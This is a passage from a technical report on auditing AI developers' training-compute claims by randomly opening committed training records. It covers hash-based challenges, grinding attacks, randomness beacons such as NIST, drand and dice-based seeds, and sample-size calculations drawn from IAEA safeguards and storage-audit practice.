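seed = H(claim | format | N | k | root)
```

Once the developer has a root, it can compute the challenge, which is the list of records to open, and publish the root and the openings together. Anyone can repeat the calculation years later. The developer cannot choose the list directly, because changing any record changes the root, and the new root gives an unrelated list.

The developer can, however, try many roots in private and publish only one that gives a favourable list, which is called grinding. For each trial, it changes the nonce of one record, leaves the faulty records as they are, and recomputes the hashes between the changed record and the root. If the new list contains a faulty record, the developer discards that root and tries again. On average, one trial in 21 passes, and an ordinary laptop can find one in well under a second.

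Attema, Fehr and Klooß (2023), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)*, prove for a broad class of protocols that a cheat who can evaluate the hash Q times increases its chance of success by a factor of at most Q + 1. The verifier therefore has to make each trial so unlikely to pass that no feasible number of trials will help. With 10% of the records faulty, this takes many more openings:

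| Openings | Chance that one trial passes | Average number of trials needed | Chip-hours to replay the openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 4.7% | 21 | 181,250 |
| 264 | Just under 2^-40 | About 1.1 trillion | 1.65 million |
| 843 | Just under 2^-128 | About 3.4×10^38 | 5.27 million |

(The table treats the draws as independent. Because the verifier never opens the same record twice, the last row could be a few dozen openings shorter.)

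An AI developer could easily run a trillion trials. A thousand processor cores, each making a million trials per second, would need about 18 minutes. The Filecoin proposal calls for at least 80 bits of security when there is no outside seed, meaning a chance of success of at most 2^-80 per trial, with 128 bits preferred.

The verifier has to open more records when a smaller share of them is faulty. If only 100 of the 10,000 records are faulty, it has to open about 5,850 records to push the chance of missing every faulty one below 2^-128, which means repeating more than half of the run.

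The Filecoin proposal compares the two versions directly. With a seed from the blockchain, a company answers 176 challenges for each layer of its encoded data, which gives 10 bits of security, or a 1 in 1,024 chance of cheating successfully. If it derives the challenges from its own commitment, it must answer 2,253 to reach 128 bits. The number of challenges and the bits of security are both 12.8 times higher, because they grow in proportion. Ten bits are enough in the first version because a cheat gets only one try per published commitment and has a deposit at stake. The proposal describes cheating as irrational in the first version and infeasible in the second.

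The extra challenges are practical for Filecoin, where by the proposal's estimate they raise the total cost of a unit of storage kept for three years by about 5%. They are also practical for digital signatures, where each repetition takes a tiny fraction of a second. According to *Tight quantum security of the Fiat-Shamir transform for commit-and-open identification schemes* (2019), the signature scheme Picnic repeats its commit-and-open step 219 times to withstand an attacker who can make 2^64 hash evaluations on a quantum computer, and twice as many times to withstand 2^128. With the example's training records, however, going from 29 openings to 843 would take the verifier another 5.1 million chip-hours.

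If the seed comes from an outside source and appears after the root, the developer can still prepare a million roots but can't tell which will get a good list, so 29 openings again leave it with a 4.7% chance of getting one. Su and colleagues hash the committed roots together with a later block hash or beacon value. Including the roots is safe because the developer fixed them before the random value appeared.

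A developer and verifier that use the Fiat–Shamir method need to choose carefully what the hash covers. Orrù and Yun call the method "notoriously easy" to get wrong, and their specification requires the hash to cover the public statement and an identifier for the application. If the hash in the example covered only the root, the developer could keep the same root and vary N or the wording of its claim until they fit that root.

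### Runs committed in stages

If the developer publishes one root at the end of the run, it has to keep the weights for all 10,000 records, about 20 petabytes, until the draw. It can also rewrite early records until the run ends. Committing in stages eases both problems. The example's run produces 96 records a day for about 104 days, so the developer could publish one root each day. After each root, a draw would select the records to keep, and the developer would delete the weights for the rest. It would then hold about 190 terabytes of recent checkpoints at a time, plus those already selected. In the much smaller experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, committing one epoch (a full pass through the training data) at a time cut checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

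However, the draws can reveal which records the verifier won't check. Suppose the verifier selects exactly 29 records from the whole run and reveals each day's selection after that day's root. Once the 29th is revealed, the developer knows that the verifier will check no later records and can fabricate all of them, on average 332 records, or three and a half days of training.

The developer can also start placing faulty records earlier. If 19 of the 29 draws have appeared by the halfway point, only ten are left for the remaining 5,000 records. A developer that puts its 1,000 faulty records in that second half escapes detection 11% of the time, more than twice as often as it should. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and state that their detection formula holds only if the scientist cannot see the draws before committing the whole run.

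The verifier could hold back all the draws until the end, but the developer would again have to store everything. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding on each record independently instead. In the example, every record would have a 0.29% chance of selection, regardless of earlier selections. The verifier would select nothing on about three days in four, but the developer could not predict the next day's selections from how many records were selected in the past week.

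The drawback is that the number of openings varies, averaging 29 with a standard deviation of about 5.4. The chance of missing all of 1,000 faulty records also rises slightly, from 4.7% to 5.5%, because the verifier will sometimes open fewer than 29. Raising each record's chance of selection to 0.305% brings this back to 4.7% but adds one or two openings on average. The verifier could instead select exactly one of each day's 96 records. The developer would then know how many records would be opened but not which ones, and the verifier would have to replay 104 segments in all.

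Each stage needs its own outside seed. If each stage's challenge were a hash of that stage's root, the developer could grind one stage at a time, an attack that Attema and colleagues describe for protocols with many rounds. Suppose the 264 openings that required about a trillion trials were spread over ten stages, with 10% of the records faulty in each. Each stage would have 26 or 27 openings and take about 16 trials to pass, so the developer would need only about 160 trials in total. With 843 openings, the total would be about 71,000, which is still trivial.

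*Synthetic PoRep*, another Filecoin proposal, saves storage by limiting the possible challenges to a predetermined number, few enough for the storage company to prepare for in advance. An AI developer could adapt this by using a hash of the root to pick 1,000 candidate records, deleting the weights that only the other 9,000 need, and waiting for an outside seed to pick 29 of the candidates. The developer could grind the candidate list, but it would gain much less than before. A typical list has 100 faulty records, and the best from a trillion trials would still have around 40. The developer would then escape detection roughly 30% of the time, and the verifier would need about 70 openings to bring this back under 5%.

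### One root per run

A timestamp proves that a root existed at a certain time, but not that it was the only one. Before the seed appears, a developer could timestamp 100 different roots for the same run with 100 services. Once it knows the seed, it presents a root whose list contains only clean records and never mentions the others. With 20 roots, at least one will pass 62% of the time, and with 100 roots, 99% of the time. The developer is grinding again, even though the seed was unpredictable and every timestamp was genuine.

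If the list depends on the root as well as the seed, the rival trees need to differ only in a single nonce. Computing the list from the seed alone would give every tree the same list, but the developer could then put the faulty records in different places in each tree.

Before the seed appears, the verifier therefore has to know which root belongs to the run. One way is to register each run before it starts and accept only the first root filed under that registration. The schemes of Su and colleagues and of Nguyen and colleagues both begin with a public description of the run, which could serve as the registration. Su and colleagues also require a single sequence of checkpoints from the declared initial model to the model the provider delivers.

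Registration has to cover runs that the developer abandons. In a staged protocol, a developer that sees a faulty record selected on day 40 might declare the run a failure, restart from a saved checkpoint under a new registration and hope that the verifier selects only sound records next time. The verifier can prevent this by still requiring the developer to open the selected record and counting a refusal as a failed check.

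Several verifiers, such as two states under a treaty, may oversee the same run. If each receives its root privately, the developer can give them different roots, each from an internally consistent tree. The verifiers therefore need to compare roots before the draw or take them from one public register. They should also check that no segment appears in the trees of two different runs, since the developer could otherwise use one stretch of honest computing to account for chip time twice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also lists protection against double-counting as a requirement for tracking how much computation a developer has used.

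## Public randomness beacons and how a sample is drawn from one

*Transaction protection by beacons* (1983), by the computer scientist Michael Rabin, proposed a public service that would broadcast random numbers at fixed times. The paper was about people who deal with each other by electronic mail, such as two parties to a contract who are each afraid to sign first. They cannot solve this problem completely without a trusted intermediary, but a beacon leaves only a small chance that one can cheat the other. For example, the beacon might broadcast a number from 1 to 100 every minute. Each party sends a message that binds its sender only if the next number is 37, and they repeat the exchange until 37 comes up. If one party receives the other's message but withholds its own, it gains an advantage only if the next number is 37.

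*Breeding unicorns*, a later paper on beacon design, points out that a beacon's numbers are no better than the ones a computer can generate itself. A beacon is useful because it lets people who don't trust each other agree on the same number. A developer and a verifier are in that position when they choose which training records to open.

### What the source has to provide

From here on, the verifier in the example opens 59 of the developer's 10,000 records, enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record if 500 are faulty. If the draw is fair, the developer escapes detection 4.8% of the time.

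That figure holds only if nobody can steer the random value or predict it before the developer publishes its root. A developer that knew the value in advance could grind. An accomplice who can choose between two values raises the developer's chance of escape to 9.4%, and one who can choose among ten raises it to 39%. Someone who sees the value first can steer the result by suppressing an unwelcome value and forcing a second draw. Anyone should also be able to confirm years later what the value was and when it appeared.

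A beacon also protects the developer. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, warn that an auditor who secretly controls a sample can, with an insider's help, make it contain too many faulty items as well as too few. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists among its goals preventing auditors from biasing a selection or being accused of it. Random selection also makes the developer's secrets safer. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 records would reveal a valuable training technique. A verifier that knew where they were and picked freely could open all 20, but a fair draw of 59 records has only an 11% chance of including any of them.

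### The NIST beacon

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a prototype beacon in 2013. Every 60 seconds, the current version publishes a pulse, which is a numbered, time-stamped message with 512 new random bits. Each pulse combines the output of at least two random number generators, one of which works by detecting photons. NIST still offered this version as a beta service in April 2026.

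NIST signs every pulse and includes in it a hash of the previous pulse. To change an old pulse, NIST would have to change all the later ones, and anyone who had saved a copy could prove it. Checking an old pulse against a recent one could require going through millions of pulses, so the format adds links to earlier hours, days, months and years. With these links, fewer than 200 pulses are enough to connect any two that are 50 years apart, according to Kelsey and colleagues.

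The signatures and the chain protect past pulses, but users still have to trust NIST about future ones. As Kelsey and colleagues explain, a corrupted beacon program could produce its "random" values by encrypting a simple counter. The output would look random to everyone except an accomplice with the key, who could predict it. The program could also prepare many pulses and publish the one it preferred. If the signing device can make about a million signatures a minute, the program can give a pulse a property that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. A list of 59 clean records comes up once in 21 times, so the program would need about a thousandth of a second to find a pulse that produces one.

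A beacon operator can limit these risks by using a device that signs slowly. It can also regularly add outside values that nobody could have known earlier, to show that it did not prepare pulses far ahead. But a Chinese verifier checking an American developer may still not want to rely on a US government agency.

### drand and the League of Entropy

The League of Entropy, a group of organisations and individuals, spreads the trust over many operators. Its members run software called drand, and none of them holds the whole signing key. drand's *Concepts* describes how they produce a value:

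1. During setup, the operators jointly create one public key and give each operator a share of the matching private key.
2. In each round, every operator signs the same message with its share and sends the partial signature to the others.
3. Anyone who has collected enough partial signatures combines them into a full signature and checks it against the public key.
4. The hash of the full signature is the random value.

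The number of partial signatures needed, called the threshold, must be more than half the number of operators. In 2023, one drand network had 21 nodes and a threshold of 11.

Each round has only one valid signature, whichever operators contribute to it, so the operators cannot steer the value. According to drand's *Security Model*, colluding operators can compute all future values if their number reaches the threshold, though they still cannot change them, and a smaller group learns nothing about them. The inability to change values does little to protect the sampling of training records, because a developer that knows a future value can instead grind its root, trying different versions until one produces a favorable sample.

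An attacker can also interfere with a round's timing. If it controls one node and knocks nearly half of the others offline, it may hold the last partial signature needed to complete the round. It then sees the random value first and decides when to release it, but cannot change it. The developer and verifier should therefore wait for the round they named, however late it is, because switching to another round would give the attacker a second chance at a favorable sample.

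The threshold also depends on sound software. In February 2025 a member of the League found a flaw that had been in drand since June 2024 and had gone unnoticed in a line-by-line review of 70,000 lines of code. A single rogue operator could have sent commands in the other operators' names, removed them from the group step by step, lowered the threshold to the number of nodes it controlled and recovered the entire key. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) reports that the developers released a fix the next day and that nobody had exploited the flaw on any major network, since many people would have noticed an attack.

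The League's default network has operated since August 2020 and produces a value every 30 seconds. A second network, quicknet, produces one every 3 seconds; drand opened it to general use after a six-week trial (drand, 2023). On 28 February 2026, drand reported 100% uptime for its main service over the previous 90 days. The League of Entropy has planned maintenance through the last quarter of 2026.

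### A beacon built on a quantum experiment

In 2025 researchers at NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder presented the Colorado University Randomness Beacon, or CURBy, which NIST describes as a public service. It derives its randomness from pairs of entangled photons. Two stations 110 metres apart each measure one photon of a pair, and the results match more closely than they could if the photons had carried predetermined results. From this test, called a Bell test, the people running the experiment can be sure that nobody, including the makers of the equipment, fixed the results in advance.

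The raw results are only partly random, so a further calculation, which needs its own random input, condenses them into 512 bits. In the design that Palfree (2024) presented, NIST records the experiment and passes the data to the university, which publishes a hash of the data and says which drand value it will use. Once that value appears, the university does the calculation and publishes the result with the data. This order prevents grinding, as it does with training records.

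Nature Asia (2025) reports that the system succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts over 40 days, or about 186 values a day. It also quotes the physicist Peter Brown, who argues that an outsider would have to alter the measurement records and the hash chains at several sites at once to manipulate the output undetected. Outsiders still have to trust that the published data came from the experiment, because the two institutions together could make up data that pass the test.

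### Block hashes and dice

Su and colleagues would accept the hash of a later blockchain block as the random value. On Bitcoin, a new block appears about every ten minutes, and companies called miners compete to produce it by repeating a costly calculation. A miner that finds a block sees its hash before anyone else and can discard the block, but doing so forfeits the reward, currently 3.125 bitcoins plus fees.

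Suppose the developer has the help of miners with a quarter of the network's computing power, and they discard every block that would put a faulty record on the list. With e as the chance of escape in a fair draw and a as the miners' share, the developer's chance becomes:

```
e / (1 − a(1 − e)) = 0.048 / (1 − 0.25 × 0.952) ≈ 6.3%
```

The miners would lose about one bitcoin on average. This is a small gain for the developer, but with half the computing power its chance would rise to 9.2%. The risk is much greater on blockchains where producing a block takes little computation, because a block producer may be able to try many versions of its block and publish the one with the most convenient hash.

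Election officials in several US states use dice as a source of public randomness. After each statewide election, Colorado checks a random sample of ballots to confirm that the machines counted them correctly. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes a public meeting at which 20 ten-sided dice were rolled to produce a 20-digit seed for selecting the sample. The Colorado Secretary of State (2020) also invited the public to watch a live stream of staff rolling the dice. According to Verified Voting, the meeting is held on the thirteenth day after the election. For the 2026 primary, Yellow Scene (2026) reports that county clerks finished counting on 10 July and the state set the seed on 13 July, so the count was complete before anyone knew which ballots the audit would examine.

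Dice are easy to understand, and they need not be perfect. Even if each die landed on one face twice as often as it should, the most likely 20-digit number would have only a 1 in 10^14 chance of coming up. Sleight of hand is a bigger worry. Whoever rolls the last die already knows the other 19 digits, and an accomplice with a phone could quickly work out all ten possible lists. If the roller can then choose how the die lands, the developer escapes 39% of the time.

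Georgia makes this harder by spreading the rolls among many people. Homan (2026), in *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, describes twenty participants who each rolled one die, though the last to roll still had the advantage. Meetings are also slow, and a developer that commits its records in daily stages over 104 days would need 104 meetings.

### Making a value harder to steer

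The corrupt miner and the last dice roller both benefit from seeing the outcome in time to change it. A delay function prevents this by making the outcome slow to calculate. The calculation takes, say, an hour however many processors someone uses, because every step needs the result of the one before. A common design starts with a number derived from the dice or the block, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, and repeats this billions of times. Whoever finishes the calculation also produces a short proof of the result that others can check quickly.

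If the developer and verifier take the seed from the end of this calculation, the dice roller would have to wait an hour to learn which digit helps. The miner would have to withhold its block for an hour, and by then other miners would almost certainly have produced the next few blocks. The delay needs a wide margin, since someone with a chip ten times faster than expected would finish in six minutes. It is also essential that nobody knows the factors of the large number, because they provide a shortcut. A delay function does not help against a beacon operator who knows the values days ahead, because the operator can do the calculation early.

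Combining sources deals with that case. If the seed is a hash of values from two independent beacons, an attacker has to corrupt both, provided that neither operator can choose its value after seeing the other's. Kelsey and colleagues prevent such a choice by having every pulse contain a hash of a random number that the operator reveals only in the next pulse. Users collect a pulse from each beacon, wait for the next pair, check the revealed numbers against the hashes and then hash everything together. If an operator reveals a different number, the mismatch is public proof of misconduct. An operator can still publish nothing, and if users respond by starting again, it gets a second draw.

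Developers and verifiers could also combine the NIST pulse for noon with the drand value for 12:10. NIST would have to publish its pulse before the drand value existed, and the drand operators could not adapt their value to the pulse. To cheat, someone would have to corrupt both NIST and at least a threshold of the drand operators. Combining drand with CURBy instead of NIST would provide less independence, because CURBy stops working if drand does.

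### Two rivals and no trusted source

Two rival states may not trust any outside beacon. They can make a random value between themselves with a method that the computer scientist Manuel Blum published in the early 1980s. Blum's example was a divorced couple in different cities who want to flip a coin by telephone to decide who gets the car. One of them commits to heads or tails, the other guesses aloud, and the first then reveals the choice. For training records, it could work like this:

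1. The developer publishes its root.
2. The verifier picks a 256-bit random number, b, and publishes its hash.
3. The developer picks a random number of its own, a, and announces it.
4. The verifier reveals b. The developer checks it against the hash, and both sides compute the seed from a, b and the root.

The verifier commits to b before it sees a, and the developer has seen only a hash of b when it chooses a, so neither can choose its number to suit the other's. Either side can therefore make the seed random by picking its own number at random.

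The verifier learns the list first, as soon as the developer announces a. If it dislikes the list, it could blame a technical fault, withhold b and ask to start again. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol between two parties can completely remove the advantage of quitting early. The two states can, however, agree on a penalty beforehand, such as the verifier losing that check if it does not reveal b within an hour. There is also a risk of espionage, because a developer that steals b before step 3 can choose a to get a list it prefers. The verifier should therefore generate b at the last moment, and the developer should have only a few minutes to answer.

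A coin flip of this kind gives only the two participants reason to trust the result. If a developer pays its own auditor, the two could agree on a and b in advance, and the public would have no way to tell. A public beacon is better for a claim meant to persuade outsiders.

### One draw in full

Suppose a developer and a regulator agree to use drand's default network. Kelsey and colleagues advise users to specify everything about the draw in advance, including what happens if the beacon fails. The two sides write a statement with these terms:

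- The claim is that the registered run used fewer than 10^26 operations, and it covers 10,000 records in the agreed format.
- The regulator will open 59 records.
- The random value is the drand value for noon UTC on 15 January 2027.
- If that value is late, both sides wait for it. If the network has closed down for good, they use the first NIST pulse after a date that they also name.
- A program with a stated hash turns the seed into record numbers.

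They can name the value before it exists because drand numbers its rounds by the clock. A future round's number is one more than the number of whole 30-second periods between the network's start and the time of that round.

The hash of the statement serves as a label for the draw. On 14 January the developer publishes the label and its Merkle root, and an independent service timestamps both. At noon the next day the drand value, or pulse, appears, and anyone can compute the list. In the notation of the Merkle tree, with SHA-256 as H:

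```
seed     = H(label | root | pulse)
y(i)     = H(seed | i)                for i = 1, 2, 3, ...
record   = 1 + (y(i) mod 10,000)
```

The label, root and pulse are each 256 bits long, so nobody can shift the boundary between them to make a different claim fit the same seed. Including the label and the root gives every developer its own list, even if hundreds use the same pulse. The counter i turns one seed into as many new values as the draw needs. Kelsey and colleagues recommend nearly the same method, with one extra hash of the seed before the counting starts.

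The expression "mod 10,000" means the remainder after dividing by 10,000, which is simply the last four decimal digits of y(i). Adding 1 turns a remainder from 0 to 9,999 into a record number from 1 to 10,000. With invented digits, the draw might run as follows:

| i | Last four digits of y(i) | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7304 | 7,305 | Added to the list |
| 2 | 0058 | 59 | Added |
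| 3 | 9999 | 10,000 | Added |
| … | … | … | … |
| 41 | 0058 | 59 | Already on the list, so skipped |
| … | … | … | … |
| 60 | 2816 | 2,817 | Added as the 59th record |

The first 59 values contain at least one repeat about 16% of the time. The program skips any repeat and keeps counting, so the regulator always opens 59 different records.

Taking remainders can make some records more likely to be drawn than others if the starting values are too short. A 16-bit value has 65,536 possibilities, which do not divide evenly by 10,000. Records 1 to 5,536 would each correspond to seven of them and the rest to only six. A developer that put its 500 faulty records among the less likely ones would raise its chance of escape from 4.8% to about 6%. With 256-bit values, the unevenness is only about one part in 10^73. Under Kelsey and colleagues' rule, the hash should be at least 128 bits longer than the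 largest number in the range, which keeps the bias negligible.

Years later, a journalist or a foreign government can repeat and check the draw on a laptop in under a second, without help from either side. They need the statement, the root with its timestamp, and the pulse. They hash the statement to confirm the label and check that the timestamp is earlier than noon on 15 January. Then they verify the signature behind the pulse with drand's public key, run the program, and compare its 59 numbers with the records the regulator says it opened.

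Outsiders can check the openings without seeing any confidential records. For each number on the list, the developer publishes the record's hash and its sibling hashes, which show which committed records the regulator should have received. If the regulator publishes the hashes of the files it examined, outsiders can confirm that they match the record hashes.

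## How many records must be opened

The calculation behind the 59 openings in the example uses four numbers: N committed records, D faulty ones, k openings, and β, the highest chance of a miss the verifier will accept. A miss is a draw that contains no faulty records although some of the unopened records are faulty. The detection probability is one minus the chance of a miss. We first assume a perfect check, one that fails every faulty record and passes every sound one.

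### The chance of a miss

Suppose the verifier opens three of ten records, and two of the ten are faulty. The first record is sound with probability 8/10. If it is, seven of the remaining nine are sound, and after that six of the remaining eight, so the chance of a miss is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 47%. Counting gives the same answer: there are 120 ways to choose three records from ten, and 56 of them avoid both faulty ones. With C(n, k) as the number of ways to choose k things from n, the general formula is

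```
P(detection) = 1 − C(N − D, k) / C(N, k)
```

When N is large, taking out one sound record barely changes the odds for the next. Each opening then finds a sound record with probability of about 1 − f, where f = D/N is the faulty share, so

```
P(detection) ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^k
```

The approximation slightly understates the detection probability, so a verifier that relies on it may open a few more records than necessary but never too few. If 500 of 10,000 records are faulty and the verifier opens 59, the chance of finding none of the faulty ones is 4.85% by the approximation and 4.81% exactly.

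Setting (1 − f)^k equal to β and solving for k gives the sample size:

```
k = ln β / ln(1 − f), rounded up
```

| Faulty share | 95% detection, any N | 99% detection, any N | 95%, exact for N = 10,000 | 99%, exact for N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 294 | 448 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2,588 | 3,689 |

If a share f of the records is faulty, the verifier must open about 3/f records for a 95% chance of detection and about 4.6/f for 99%. Going from 95% to 99% therefore takes about half again as many openings, whereas detecting a faulty share one-tenth as large takes ten times as many. Replaying 59 records uses 0.6% as much computation as the original run, and replaying 2,588 uses 26%.

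### When the number of records matters

For a given share of faulty records, the total number of records has little effect on how many the verifier must open, because the chance that one opening finds a fault depends on the share. If 5% are faulty, the verifier must open 57 records out of 1,000, or 59 out of a million, to have a 95% chance of finding a fault. The number is much lower only for very small sets, such as 45 out of 100.

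The same calculation applies to checking data storage companies. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) showed in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* how a customer can check that a company still holds a file, without downloading it, by asking for proof about randomly chosen blocks. A longer version, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives the example of a file with 10,000 blocks, 1% of them corrupted. Checking 460 random blocks, one more than the 459 in the table's 1% row, detects the corruption with a probability above 99%.

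When the number of faulty records is small and fixed, the number of openings needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of records. If a developer used a forbidden dataset in ten segments, a 95% chance of detection requires opening 2,588 of 10,000 records, but about 25,900 of 100,000. With a single faulty record, the chance of finding it by opening k of N records is k/N, so a 95% chance requires opening 9,500 of 10,000, which is close to repeating the whole run. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own scheme, where a scientist who tampered with one segment, for example to plant a backdoor, would have only a 1.5% to 12% chance of being caught.

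Ateniese and colleagues protect stored files with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundant data to rebuild a few lost blocks. A storage company then has to corrupt many blocks to do lasting damage, and a random sample will probably detect the corruption. Nothing comparable can undo the effect of one forbidden training segment on a finished model.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses a formula suited to small numbers of faults. Its logic starts from the faulty records instead of the openings. Each faulty record stays closed with probability 1 − k/N, so all D stay closed with a probability of about (1 − k/N)^D. Setting this equal to β gives

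```
k = N(1 − β^(1/D))
```

In a worked example from IAEA (1982), a plant has 12,000 items with 20 kg of uranium each. Someone who wants to remove 1,500 kg and conceal the loss has to empty at least 75 of them. The formula gives a sample of 470 items for a 95% chance of detection.

This formula also errs toward opening too many records. According to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, its result exceeds the exact number by at most three items in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards. With ten faulty records among 10,000 and a 95% target, the formula gives 2,589 openings, one more than necessary, while the 3/f rule gives 3,000.

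### How many faulty records a false claim needs

The verifier doesn't know D, but it can often work out the smallest D that would make the claim false. In the running example, the claim is false only if the developer has hidden at least 10^25 operations, which takes 1,112 faulty records if each omits as many operations as it reports.

A record's chip time limits how much computation a developer can hide in it. Suppose the stated counts imply that the chips ran at 40% of capacity. If chips can reach at most 90%, the developer could hide up to 1.25 times the computation each record states, and would need at least 889 faulty records to make this claim false. The verifier would then have to open 33 records for a 95% chance of finding a faulty one, rather than the 59 needed if only 500 were faulty.

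A claim that the run never used a certain dataset gives no such minimum, since one faulty record makes the claim false. The verifier can only choose a share of faulty records that it considers serious and accept that it will probably miss anything much smaller.

A dishonest developer can also choose between a few large lies and many small ones. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, explain that IAEA experts calculate the chance of detection across the whole range, from a few emptied items to many slightly depleted ones, and report the lowest figure. The paper's example uses invented but representative figures for a uranium enrichment plant. The diverter's best plan is to take 59.8 of the 60 kg of uranium-235 in a single cylinder and make up the rest from depleted uranium elsewhere. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500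 cylinders of enriched uranium, so they have an 8.8% chance of measuring the emptied one. Their overall chance of detecting the plan, including through the depleted uranium, is only 11.2%.

Small lies are harder to recognise, even in an opened record. If the check recognises a faulty record with probability p, which the IAEA calls the identification probability, then

```
P(miss) = Σ P(i faulty records among the k opened) × (1 − p)^i  ≈  (1 − pf)^k
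```

where the sum runs over i from 0 to k. With 5% of records faulty and p = 0.8, 95% detection takes 74 openings instead of 59. If p is zero, no number of openings is enough. The developer in the example could spread its 10^25 hidden operations evenly, so that each record's true count was 11% above the stated one. A check that tolerates errors of 20% would pass every record.

The verifier can counter both strategies with an easy, rough check on many records and a laborious, precise one on a few, as IAEA inspectors do. In the example with 12,000 items, the 470 rough checks catch items missing more than a fifth of their uranium. Someone who stays under that limit has to tamper with 375 items instead of 75, so 96 precise measurements are enough to catch them.

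For the compute claim, suppose that a rough check exposes any record in which the developer hides more than a fifth of the stated count. A developer that hides less than this in each record needs at least 5,556 faulty records, more than half the total, and four replays would catch at least one of them with 96% probability. Doing 33 rough checks and replaying four other records keeps the chance of missing the deception below 5%, even if the developer mixes large and small lies.

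### What 95% means

A 95% detection probability means that if the developer has at least 500 faulty records, at least 95% of the possible lists of 59 records will include one or more of them. It does not mean that a claim that passes is 95% likely to be true, or that 95% of the records are sound.

The chance that a claim that passes is true also depends on how common false claims are. Suppose the verifier checks 1,000 claims, of which 300 are false, each with 500 faulty records. If it opens 59 records per claim, it catches about 286 false claims and misses 14. All 700 true claims pass, so 98% of the claims that pass are true. If 900 of the 1,000 claims were false, then at the same detection probability about 43 of them would pass alongside 100 true ones, and only 70% of the claims that pass would be true.

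The figure also depends on the share of records that are faulty. If a developer has only ten faulty records, opening 59 gives a 5.7% chance of finding one, so a clean result hardly changes the odds that the developer has faulty records. Guidance for plant inspectors from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) likewise states that sampling can never prove a pest is absent from a shipment, only that infestation is below a stated level, with a known level of confidence.

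The 95% target is arbitrary. The IAEA safeguards glossary lists common targets of 20%, 50% and 90%, labelled low, medium and high. If 5% of records are faulty, meeting these targets would require opening 5, 14 and 45 records respectively. A modest target can still deter a developer that expects many checks. If a developer cheats on five runs, each with a 50% chance of detection, it has only a 3% chance of escaping detection on all five. The deterrent effect also depends on the penalty.

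### Sound records that fail the check

A replay occasionally differs from the record by more than the tolerance even though the developer did nothing wrong. If this happens to 0.5% of sound records and the verifier rejects the claim after any failure, an honest developer fails a check of 59 records with probability 1 − 0.995^59, or 26%.

This rate is realistic. Su and colleagues set their tolerance from the first 100 steps of honest training and applied it to the next 3,000. It rejected up to 0.433% of those steps, depending on the model. Tripling the tolerance helped, but a tripled tolerance set on one dataset still rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals on another. At that rate, an honest developer would fail a 59-record check 48% of the time.

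For their deposit calculations, Su and colleagues assume that an honest provider fails a whole audit 0.5% of the time. One of their recommended settings opens 25 intervals, so this assumption holds only if no more than about 0.02% of honest intervals fail. Their tests with the tripled tolerance often produced no false rejections, but at the 1.1% rate, an honest provider would fail a 25-interval audit 24% of the time.

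The verifier can reduce false alarms by allowing a few failures and opening more records to compensate. If it allows c failures, it needs a k large enough that a developer with faulty share f would rarely have c or fewer:

```
Σ C(k, j) f^j (1 − f)^(k−j) ≤ β,   for j from 0 to c
```

For a 5% faulty share and 95% detection, this gives:

| Failures allowed | Openings needed | False alarms if 0.5% of sound records fail |
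|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 26% |
| 1 | 93 | 8% |
| 2 | 124 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 153 | 0.8% |

The IAEA generally keeps false alarms to a rate such as 1%. Meeting that standard here would require opening 153 records, 2.6 times as many as with a perfect check, and would use 1.5% as much compute as the original run.

The table assumes that honest failures are independent, but they may cluster, for example if one batch of chips rounds numbers differently or one part of the data produces unusually large differences. A draw that hits such a cluster could easily produce four failures in an honest run. The verifier should also excuse only mismatches that could plausibly come from rounding. It should not excuse a replay that shows twice the stated number of operations, even under a rule that allows two failures.

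Another option is to investigate each failure before counting it. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* describes this as the IAEA's practice, in which a difference above the threshold raises an alarm and inspectors then look for the cause. With 59 openings and a 0.5% mismatch rate, an honest developer would face an investigation in about one of every four checks. Investigating usually takes far less work than another 94 replays, but it works only if it can reliably tell a rounding error from a fault, since a developer can always offer an innocent explanation.

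### Records of different sizes

Drawing every record with equal probability works well when the records are about the same size. It fails if the developer can put a tenth of its run into one very long record. The agreed format can rule out such records, but some variation in size may be unavoidable, for instance if crashes cut segments short.

The solution is to draw units of computation instead of records. The developer publishes each record's declared chip-hours along with the root, and the verifier numbers all the chip-hours from 1 to the total, T. The verifier uses the seed to pick chip-hours at random and opens the records that contain them. A record with a tenth of the chip-hours has a 10% chance of being selected in each draw, so 29 draws have a 95% chance of selecting it at least once.

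Financial auditors use the same method, called monetary-unit sampling, to look for overstated accounts. They pick individual dollars from the books and examine the invoice or account each one belongs to, so an entry of $1 million is a thousand times as likely to come up as one of $1,000.

The method also limits the total amount that the developer could have overstated. A developer might overstate the computation in its records to explain what its chips were doing while they in fact worked on a secret project. If the overstatement adds up to M chip-hours, each draw lands on an overstated record with a probability of at least M/T. The probability is higher if records are only partly false, because a draw that lands on the true part of such a record also leads the verifier to open it. The chance of a miss is therefore at most (1 − M/T)^k. After k clean draws, the verifier can say with 95% confidence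 that

```
M < T(1 − 0.05^(1/k))  ≈  3T/k
```

With 59 clean draws and a total of 62.5 million chip-hours, the limit is 3.1 million. With 299 draws, it falls to about 620,000.

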